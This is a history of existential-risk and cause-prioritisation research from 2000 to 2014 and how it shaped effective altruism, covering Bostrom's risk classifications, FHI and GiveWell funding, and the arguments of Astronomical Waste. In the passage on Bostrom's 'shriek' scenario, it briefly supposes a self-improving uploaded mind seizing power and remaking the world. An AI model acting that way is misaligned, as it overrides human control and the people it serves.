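# Macrostrategy and cause-prioritisation research, 2000 to 2014, and its influence on effective altruism

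## The question these researchers asked, and the earlier work they drew on

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing broad problems, such as malaria or nuclear war, to find where extra money or work would do the most good. Macrostrategy is the study of how present-day actions may affect humanity's long-term future. Between about 2000 and 2014, a small network of philosophers, charity analysts and online writers worked on both, though the word "macrostrategy" came into use only late in the period. They shared the question of which problem should come first, given limited money and time, and how far into the future to look before deciding. Much of their work influenced effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011 and whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then do it.

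Which problem comes first can depend on how far ahead one looks. Someone who considers only the next ten years may well fund malaria nets, but someone who considers the next ten million years may decide that preventing human extinction outweighs everything else, even if the chance of making a difference is tiny.

### The basic terms

In this literature, a cause is a broad problem area rather than a single charity or project. Comparing malaria with nuclear war is even harder than comparing two malaria charities, because the results come in different units, at different times and with very different degrees of certainty.

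Most of these writers compared uncertain options by expected value. They multiplied the value of each possible outcome by its probability and added the results. Suppose a donor must choose between two grants of the same size. Grant A will certainly save 3 lives. Grant B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, and otherwise does nothing. Grant B's expected value is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 lives, so it ranks above A, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, however, B is worth only 1 life and A ranks higher. The two grants are equal at 3 in 10,000, and for a disaster that has never happened, nobody has a record of past cases from which to tell these probabilities apart.

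The standard definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would, even if it killed no one. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes any risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one.

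The word "potential" brings in a value judgement. Bostrom conceded that some of his scenarios count as existential disasters only if one already holds a certain view about which futures are desirable, and he left this problem open. He noted that if what matters is that people now alive enjoy a technologically transformed future, then reaching it smoothly but eighty years late would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead.

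### Three groups

Three groups took up the question. One group, the charity evaluators, wanted to know which donations worked. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, some colleagues in the finance industry looked for the best places to give and found that good data often did not exist; two of them started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. They could build on the work of development economists, who had been testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials since the 1990s.

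Moral philosophers in Oxford were asking what a well-off person owes to strangers, including those not yet born. One of them, Toby Ord, calculated that a charity could cure someone of blindness for only about £24, and that by living modestly on a professor's salary he could pay for around 42,000 cures over his life, or roughly £1 million in donations.

The third group consisted of futurists and the "rationalists", who wrote online about how to reason without fooling themselves. They expected machine intelligence and other new technologies to transform the world, perhaps soon, and worried that the change would go badly.

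The groups overlapped from early on. Bostrom was both an Oxford philosopher and a futurist. Ord, his fellow philosopher Will MacAskill and the researchers Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik all used Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians (people who judge acts by the total happiness they produce). But the groups differed on what counts as a good reason to fund something, and still did after they merged.

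### Distant poverty

The moral case for giving to strangers had been in print for three decades. Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his example, a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer argued that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes any difference to this duty. He noted that Britain had given £14.75 million for the refugees and had already spent more than £275 million on developing Concorde.

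Ord went on to start Giving What We Can, whose guide *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits the essay with inspiring the modern effective giving movement. Yet Singer gave his readers no method for choosing between charities. He assumed that expert observers on the spot could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on the same block. GiveWell's founders ran into trouble when they tried to check this empirical assumption.

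### Extinction as a separate loss

The idea that human extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves comes largely from the nuclear debate of the early 1980s. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell asked readers to imagine a substance that sterilised everyone but did no other harm. Nobody would die sooner, but the species would still end. Extinction therefore involves the loss of all future generations as well as the deaths of the living.

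Schell was careful about the science, listing substantial reasons to think that a nuclear war would not kill everyone and claiming only that it could. His next step was weaker. He wrote that the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite" and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people must act as though extinction were certain. But if any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-trillion risk is as urgent as a one-in-ten risk, and people cannot use the argument to decide which danger to work on first.

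In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) gave a finite estimate of how many future people extinction would prevent from living. He assumed a static population of about five billion, lifetimes of about 100 years and a further ten million years for the species, which is roughly typical for a successful one. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes and some 500 trillion people yet to come, making extinction about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions. Every later calculation of this type has the same structure and the same weakness, because the result depends almost entirely on how long humanity is assumed to last otherwise and on whether people who never come to exist count as a loss.

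A year later, in *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gave the comparison its best-known form. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He thought non-utilitarians could agree, because people who care little about the sum of happiness, and more about science, art and progress towards a just world, should expect the highest achievements to lie ahead.

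The same book also gives grounds for an objection to Parfit's conclusion about extinction. He showed that large social choices change which people are later born, so a policy with terrible effects in the far future may not be worse for any particular person. He looked for a theory of beneficence that could handle this, but reported that he had not found one. The philosophers of the 2000s adopted his conclusion without such a theory to support it.

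### Catastrophe as a subject

Three books then took the end of humanity or civilisation as their main subject. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996 and summarised it in a newspaper article, *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996). He listed nuclear war, engineered disease, ozone loss, runaway warming, accidents in particle physics, self-replicating "grey goo" and the replacement of people by computers. He first guessed that dangers like these posed a 5% chance of extinction within five centuries, then raised his estimate to 40% because of the "doomsday argument".

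That argument starts from Leslie's count that about one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today have an ordinary place in the sequence of all humans. If it lasts and spreads, perhaps only one in 10,000 humans will have lived at our time or earlier, which would make our position surprising. Evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it less surprising, so early extinction becomes more credible. Taken literally, those figures favour early extinction by a factor of 1,000, which would raise its probability from 5% to about 98%. Leslie's estimate of 40% corresponds to a factor of about 13, so it involved a good deal of judgement. A reviewer in the London Review of Books found the book more interesting for what it reveals about how people think about risk and probability than for anything about our demise. Bostrom took the argument seriously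 but concluded that some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in our case.

The next book was *Our Final Century* by the astronomer Martin Rees, who set out its theme in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003). His main worry was that destructive power was passing from a few governments to ordinary citizens, so that one loner with an engineered virus could do damage that once took a superpower. Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted the book's headline estimate that the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century are "no better than 50-50", and replied that he had more faith in human ingenuity.

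Leslie's estimate is of extinction within 500 years, Rees's concerns the fate of civilisation within 100 years, and Bostrom's is of existential disaster with no time limit. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put that chance below 25%. Readers often compare the three figures, although they are personal judgements about different things.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to four catastrophic risks: asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, was persuaded that each deserved more effort, but found that the arguments were specific to each risk and that the common framework was thin and unevenly applied. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which a hostile review from the Mises Institute singled out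 as absurd. The figure is also odd because it comes to about $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive, which leaves almost nothing for the future generations whom Schell and Sagan had counted. Posner later contributed a chapter, *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), to a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

### The transhumanist mailing lists

The last source, transhumanism, was less respectable. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and in the 1990s they argued about this on email lists. A chronology by James Norris dates the Extropy Institute to 1991 and the World Transhumanist Association to 1998. Bostrom co-founded the association, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, was a regular on the Extropians' list.

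These circles contributed the belief that the worst dangers would come from technologies that did not yet exist. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. Two years later, Posner set aside both nanomachines and hostile superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advances to become real threats. Neither man had data, and Bostrom offered his ranking only as a basis for discussion. Few people in the field would put nanotechnology first today.

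### Dates, 2000 to 2014

Most of these dates come from Norris, the EA Forum and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*. The *Timeline* gives February 2011 for the launch of Giving What We Can, while Norris and the EA Forum give 2009. The 2011 date seems likely to be a mix-up with the soft launch of 80,000 Hours, which the EA Forum dates to February 2011.

- 2000: founding of the Singularity Institute, to work on artificial intelligence
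- 2002: Bostrom's *Existential Risks*
- 2003: Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, on the value lost while the resources of space go unused
- 2003: the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a centre for trials of anti-poverty programmes
- 2004: the Copenhagen Consensus, in which economists rank responses to global problems
- 2005: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford, under Bostrom
- 2006: *Overcoming Bias*, the first of the main rationalist blogs
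- 2007: GiveWell
- 2008: *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume by Bostrom and Ćirković
- 2009: the rationalist site *LessWrong*
- November 2009: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income
- 2011: GiveWell Labs, set up to look beyond GiveWell's usual charities
- 2011: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice
- December 2011: a vote on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism"
- 2012: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge
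- 2013: Nick Beckstead's thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future
- 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- 2014: GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project
- 2014: the Global Priorities Project, Oxford

### Kinds of evidence

The following sections cover the organisations and their money, then the research, and then the evidence about its influence. The research is grouped by type of evidence because a chronological account would mix claims that deserve very different degrees of trust. The types are philosophical argument, bounds on probability, surveys of experts, cost-effectiveness data and investigations of whole causes.

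Experiments could inform only part of this work. A researcher who wants to know whether a health programme saves lives can give it to some villages and not others, then compare deaths. Nobody can study human extinction this way, because there is only one humanity and the outcome may be centuries away. Even parts of the problem are hard to test. Sagan pointed out that scientists had no experimental information, "even for aquaria or terraria", on the combined effects of the cold, darkness, toxic smoke and radiation that he expected after a nuclear war.

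Asteroids are the partial exception, because astronomers can track them and study old craters. Parson gives an expected toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest impacts. Most of the other dangers have no such record. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his view that people struggle to take an event seriously when they have no historical frequency for it.

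Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about how likely extinction is. Bostrom pointed out that even if life on the vast majority of Earth-like planets died out before intelligence evolved, any observers would still find themselves on one of the planets where it survived.

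## The organisations, the people and who paid for them

The organisations in this network started small. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in Oxford with three salaried researchers under Bostrom, GiveWell started with its two founders, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had no paid staff until the summer of 2012. At that size, one donor or one conversation could determine whether a line of research existed. Insiders wrote most of the histories, often a decade later, and documents from the time sometimes contradict their accounts.

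### FHI and James Martin's money

James Martin made his fortune in information technology and wrote more than 100 books, many about the future. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid to start FHI. Bostrom had already come across Martin, who produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office.

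In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough retells a story that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner. But in a book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Ough notes that Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so the only remaining account is a second-hand anecdote.

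Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is the fullest account of the institute. Sandberg was one of its first three researchers and stayed until FHI closed in 2024, and he warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. He knew Bostrom from the Extropians' email list, and when he arrived in January 2006, both men lodged in Derek Parfit's house. The institute therefore had personal ties to both the transhumanist lists and Oxford moral philosophy from the start.

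Martin's first grant covered only three years. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI worked on cognitive enhancement with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared its offices. Sandberg recalls that the researchers produced the required "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions they cared about. They felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, partly because outside faculty members sat on their appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and five books. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment by someone at the institute, who said it worked on less relevant subjects because it lacked unrestricted money. FHI's early publication list is therefore a poor guide to what its staff thought most important.

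By April 2006, FHI was already considering which questions to prioritise. Bostrom wrote in a progress report that month that it would choose questions it could analyse and on which new insights would do most to help humanity "navigate its future".

Sandberg gives these sums for the institute's main supporters:

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through Oxford's Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
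| Martin School, for a programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, in addition to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| A small number of private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

He summarises the funding for 2005 to 2016 as 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, which roughly fits the table. These percentages omit the EU money and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, so they seem to cover only FHI's regular supporters.

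They also understate how much FHI depended on Martin early on. Amlin began funding the institute only in 2013, so for its first seven years it ran mainly on Martin's grant, which averaged less than £200,000 a year. Amlin paid for the research because insurers all relied on the same few catastrophe models, and it wanted to know whether a shared error could cause many insurers to fail at once. Sandberg found the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI. Open Philanthropy's much larger grants began in 2017.

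### Blogs and forums

In November 2006 FHI helped start the group blog *Overcoming Bias*. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blog later became Hanson's personal blog, and *LessWrong* grew out of it in 2009. In a talk on the movement's history, Ord and MacAskill (2016) described FHI as a sponsor of both sites. Ord, who worked at FHI, also said he was the one who told the *LessWrong* writers about GiveWell. They wanted numbers about charity, and over the years their site carried more discussion of what they called "optimal philanthropy" alongside existential risk.

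Felicifia, a website for utilitarians, began in 2006 as Seth Baum's blog. According to Jacy Reese Anthis's *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022), Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper turned it into a public forum in 2008. Anthis found it as a teenager in rural Texas. In January 2010 he asked on the forum which careers would do the most good, and other users suggested earning money to give away, working directly on a problem, or building a movement.

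The career charity 80,000 Hours appeared in Oxford about a year later with similar ideas, and Ord and MacAskill both used the Felicifia forum. This suggests influence, although Ord remembers discussing career choice with MacAskill as early as 2009. Felicifia went offline in 2018. A former user has kept an archive of it since 2020, but Anthis says that much of the email and social media discussion from those years is lost. As a result, nobody can now establish where many of the ideas came from.

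One regular, Brian Tomasik, published long essays on his website about reducing suffering, including that of wild animals. He worried that a larger future might contain more misery, so he did not share Bostrom's confidence that humanity's survival and expansion would be good. In 2013 he helped found the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to prevent suffering in the long run.

### GiveWell

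GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, worked at the investment company Bridgewater Associates, where they and six colleagues researched charities in their spare time. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, private foundations refused to share what they had learned about which programmes worked. In 2007 the two men, both 26, left to do the research full time, and Karnofsky's salary fell from $275,000 to $65,000.

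GiveWell says it started with $300,000 from its founders' former co-workers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quest for the Best* (December 2007) gives $325,000, including $10,000 from Karnofsky. Either way, nearly all the money came from people at one firm. GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* names Greg Jensen, who had supervised both founders at that firm, as one of its major financial supporters.

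The *Chronicle* article is valuable because it was written before anyone knew how GiveWell would turn out. GiveWell planned to award $140,000 in grants in its first year, across five causes that the founders had picked in advance, only two of which concerned Africa. It asked more than 1,000 charities to fill in a survey; 310 replied and more than 130 applied for a grant. The first results covered job training in New York, where GiveWell recommended four of 19 applicants. Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had underestimated how long a proper review takes, and he called errors about one charity in a draft report "inexcusable". Trent Stamp of Charity Navigator, which GiveWell had criticised, distrusted newcomers who claimed to be smarter than everyone else in the field.

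GiveWell began by comparing charities within each cause, rather than asking which cause mattered most. Ord and MacAskill say that it focused on global poverty only after finding that programmes for Americans could not compete. In their talk, they also date GiveWell's first recommendations to 2008, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported some in December 2007. They were giving dates from memory, so others in the talk may also be slightly wrong.

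### Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours

In 2005 Toby Ord, then a graduate student at Oxford, chose an essay question on whether we ought to forgo a luxury whenever that would save someone's life. He read the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger, and decided to give away most of what he would ever earn. The following year he began planning an organisation for people who wanted to do the same.

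Ord met Will MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, in the spring of 2009. MacAskill had spent the previous summer raising money for the aid charity Care International and was frustrated that many academics accepted Singer's argument without acting on it. They planned to talk for an hour in a college graveyard but talked for five. Both men tell the story in Ord and MacAskill. MacAskill remembers that Ord also mentioned existential risk, and that he thought Ord was "literally insane" on that subject.

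Giving What We Can launched in November 2009 with 23 members, who pledged 10% of their income. It counts Ord's wife Bernadette Young, a doctor in training, as its third founder, and names the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer among the prominent people who joined at the start. Kremer was a pioneer of randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, so the Oxford philosophers had a direct link to the researchers whose evidence they needed. Within a year, according to Giving What We Can, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million. That is about $330,000 each, so most of it was money they expected to give over their careers.

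According to the same web page, Ord himself decided in 2009 to give. That must be wrong, because the EA Forum quotes a Felicifia post from September 2007 in which he wrote about his plans.

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011, first under the name High Impact Careers and briefly as 70,000 Hours. It had a soft launch in February, but sources also give July and October as its founding date. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more.

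Neither group had an office. One summer, staff worked on a balcony above the dining hall of Exeter College, and Todd recalls in an interview for 80,000 Hours that up to 200 people ate below them at every meal. The organisation later rented a tiny room behind an estate agent's, and an early donor who visited asked whether it was legal.

### How effective altruism got its name

By August 2011 the two groups wanted to hire people, so they needed to register as a charity and choose a name for it. MacAskill used the old emails to write *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014), so this episode is better documented than most. In an email of October 2011 he complained that the group had no word for someone who tries to do as much good as possible. The usual term was "do-gooder", or jokingly "super-hardcore do-gooder".

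The group brainstormed by combining words such as "rational", "effective" and "optimal" with words such as "altruist" and "utilitarian". On 5 December 2011, 17 people voted on a shortlist of 15 names, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. The shortlist also included "Rational Altruist Community", "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". Among the voters were Ord, MacAskill, Todd and Nick Beckstead, whose thesis on the far future came out two years later.

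Nobody meant to name a movement when they chose "effective altruism" for the centre. MacAskill expected the centre to be a legal shell with no public presence and thought the phrase too abstract to catch on. Two people from Leverage Research, an American research group founded in 2011, disagreed, and he concedes that they were right. The movement still had no settled name in March 2012, when the blogger Jeff Kaufman published *A Name for a Movement?*. The post listed "Effective Altruism" with "Smart Giving", "Efficient Charity" and others, and Kaufman leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". In a February 2013 update he wrote that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". MacAskill thinks that a TED talk by Singer, which went online in May 2013, made the name permanent.

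The Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA* says the group invented the term. Readers of MacAskill's history pointed out earlier uses: a January 2003 page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and Yudkowsky's use of "effective altruist" in 2007. Yudkowsky replied that crediting him with coining it might be too generous. The Oxford group, whose vote brought the term into general use, may have remembered it from *LessWrong* circles or come up with it independently.

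Michelle Hutchinson, whose job was to register the charity, recalls in *Why I give* that it hired its first paid staff in the summer of 2012. FHI later shared offices with the centre, and in 2014 the two set up the Global Priorities Project together.

### New institutes for catastrophic risk, and their donors

Seth Baum, who had started Felicifia, and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. According to GCRI, they met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main professional society, so the institute's background was closer to risk assessment than to moral philosophy. Its vocabulary caused some confusion, and Baum (2015) explained that by "global catastrophic risk" the institute meant catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what Bostrom called existential risk.

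One of GCRI's supporters was Gordon Irlam, a software engineer who had worked at Google and ran a small foundation. Between 2000 and 2019 the foundation gave away about $1.7 million, including $326,000 to GCRI, $120,000 to FHI, $55,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and $50,000 to Giving What We Can. These totals run past 2014, so they overstate what the groups received from him in their early years. The largest share, 39%, went to the RESULTS Educational Fund, which worked against poverty.

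The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge grew out of a chance meeting in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Price writes in CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from heart disease or cancer. They went to see Rees, who had written *Our Final Century*, and according to CSER (2021) the three co-founded the centre. It opened in 2012. Tallinn became one of the early donors to this kind of work. The centre's first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator until then, and Sandberg credits him with making the centre a reality.

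Few people worked on these risks, so an outsider had few experts to consult. When GiveWell first looked into global catastrophic risks, it relied mainly on conversations with two people, Carl Shulman of FHI and Baum of GCRI, and called its own investigation "rather cursory". Both men had been part of the Felicifia forum and could easily have shared the same blind spots. In October 2013 GiveWell asked Baum about the likelihood of the risks and about the organisations working on them, which included his own, and it published notes of the conversation.

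### The 2013 summit

By 2013 the charity evaluators, the Oxford philosophers and the rationalists knew of one another mostly through websites. That year Leverage Research brought many of them together for seven days in the San Francisco Bay Area, at the first Effective Altruism Summit. The attendees listed on the EA Forum include staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, as well as from an animal charity and a student network. Singer, Karnofsky, Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel gave the main speeches. The list doesn't include FHI, GCRI or the Cambridge centre, which suggests that the academic institutes were still somewhat separate from the movement.

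People who attended the same event could still disagree about what to fund. In a survey the next year, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported at least one of three causes related to the far future or existential risk. Respondents could choose more than one cause, so many must have supported both kinds.

### Disputes over credit

Anthis describes effective altruism as growing out of four communities that came together between 2008 and 2012: the Singularity Institute and *LessWrong*, GiveWell, Felicifia, and the Oxford charities. He gives Felicifia the most space because he took part in it. Another Felicifia organiser accepted the list but ranked the forum third or fourth in importance, since Oxford had built most of the movement's institutions. Neither had a way to measure how much of the founding work Ord and MacAskill did, but the organiser guessed perhaps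 20%, and Anthis thought it was much less.

People disagree about who founded the student network that attended the summit. Anthis writes that he and Mark Lee of Leverage Research started it in 2012, but several others who were around at the time remember it as Lee's organisation.

Sandberg says that FHI and effective altruism influenced each other. In his account, the movement took existential risk and macrostrategy from FHI, and FHI learned to choose topics by asking where its own work would make the greatest difference. FHI's influence on the movement is plausible, given that Ord was at FHI and was talking about existential risk before the movement had a name. It is harder to accept that FHI learned its way of choosing topics from the movement. Bostrom's progress report shows FHI already choosing topics by expected benefit in April 2006, three years before Giving What We Can existed, so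 the movement at most strengthened the habit.

Ough is an outsider, but he relied heavily on interviews with FHI's former staff and on Sandberg's report, so his agreement with them is little extra evidence that they are right. The magazine that published his article also discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest funder in its later years.

Anthis and his critic do agree that something like effective altruism would probably have appeared without Ord and MacAskill. The best evidence is Irlam's essay "Making a difference", last edited in January 2004. He argued that a person who takes a charity job does only the good that the next best candidate would not have done, and that someone with well-paid skills may do more good by earning money and donating it. 80,000 Hours, founded more than seven years later, made both arguments famous.

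## Philosophical arguments that the far future matters most

Before FHI opened, Bostrom wrote two papers that later arguments about the far future build on. "Existential Risks" (2002) defined the field's main terms and proposed a rule for action, which was to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) roughly estimated how many lives could be supported with the energy of the stars, including simulated lives run on computers, and argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before everything else. Readers can check each step of this argument, though they can't test its moral premises by experiment.

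### Bostrom's classification of risks

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity together give six kinds of risk, which he illustrated with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
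| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Nick Bostrom called a disaster endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good, as a life sentence in prison does. This is why his definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. By probability he meant the best estimate people can make with what they know. The first atomic bomb test therefore carried an existential risk, because there was concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although this later proved physically impossible.

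He sorted existential disasters into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, humans survive but never reach "posthumanity", his word for a technologically transformed successor to present-day humans. For example, civilisation might collapse and be unable to rebuild because it had used up the easily extracted coal and oil. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but takes a very narrow form. For example, someone might copy a human mind onto a computer, and that mind might improve itself, seize power and remake the world to suit its own preferences.

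In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses what people value. Bostrom's main example was evolutionary. If minds can copy themselves instantly, those that devote all their resources to work and expansion may crowd out those that devote some to play. A society that never developed advanced technology would count as a crunch, even if its members were content. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, gave shrieks a substantial probability, and wanted long-term planners to take the evolutionary whimper seriously.

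Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can rule out extinction completely, so every action has the same worst possible result, and maximin would recommend whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near. He called maxipok a suggestion with exceptions, since people have other moral aims. Still, he thought that if a state refused to control nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, other states should be ready to use force against it.

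### The cost of delay

Stars pour out energy that nobody uses. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many human lives that energy could support, in four steps:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could build computers around each star that perform about 10⁴² operations per second. That makes 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster.
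3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings adds little. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at any one time.
4. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

He gave a second estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and the loss would be over 10¹³ lives per second. At that rate, Sagan's 500 trillion future people would be lost in under a minute.

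The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and some of the inputs are weak. The figure for computing power per star, for example, came from an unpublished manuscript. Bostrom argued that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge.

### Why safety outranks speed

Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over faster technological progress, even though, on these figures, settling space one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could save. Suppose a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate of v per year for T years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v × T to the expected value of the future, while a delay of d years loses at most v × d. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T, so if T is a billion years, the one-point cut in risk outweighs any delay shorter than ten million years.

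Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) compared the value of reducing existential risk with that of colonising space sooner. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". People could realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, so he concluded that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

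The rate v cancels out of this comparison, so ranking safety above speed depends only on the length of the future, not on the number of stars or the speed of brains. The large numbers matter when a donor compares reducing extinction risk with buying malaria nets, but the donor also needs to know how much a given reduction in risk costs, and Bostrom did not estimate that cost.

### What the argument assumes

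Bostrom wanted the argument to reach beyond utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty can also accept it if at least a significant part of what they value adds up across people, so that one person's happiness does not count for less because many others are also happy. They must also believe that future lives will be worth living, and not discount the future much simply because it is later.

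He thought the argument could hold under "some degree" of discounting, but it cannot hold under much. At a constant discount rate of 3% a year, a delay of about four months loses as much value as an extra percentage point of risk, however long the future lasts. At 0.01% a year, the equivalent delay is a century, which is longer than most delays people could cause. So the case for putting safety before speed is secure at very low discount rates but doubtful at the rates economists commonly use.

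### Beckstead's thesis

Nick Beckstead wrote the period's longest treatment of the argument. He had worked with most of the groups interested in it. By July 2013 he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and had just joined FHI, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview on MIRI's website (Muehlhauser, 2013).

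His doctoral thesis at Rutgers University did not depend on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, used four weaker assumptions:

- Period Independence: what a period of history adds to the value of the whole does not depend on what happens in other periods.
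- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

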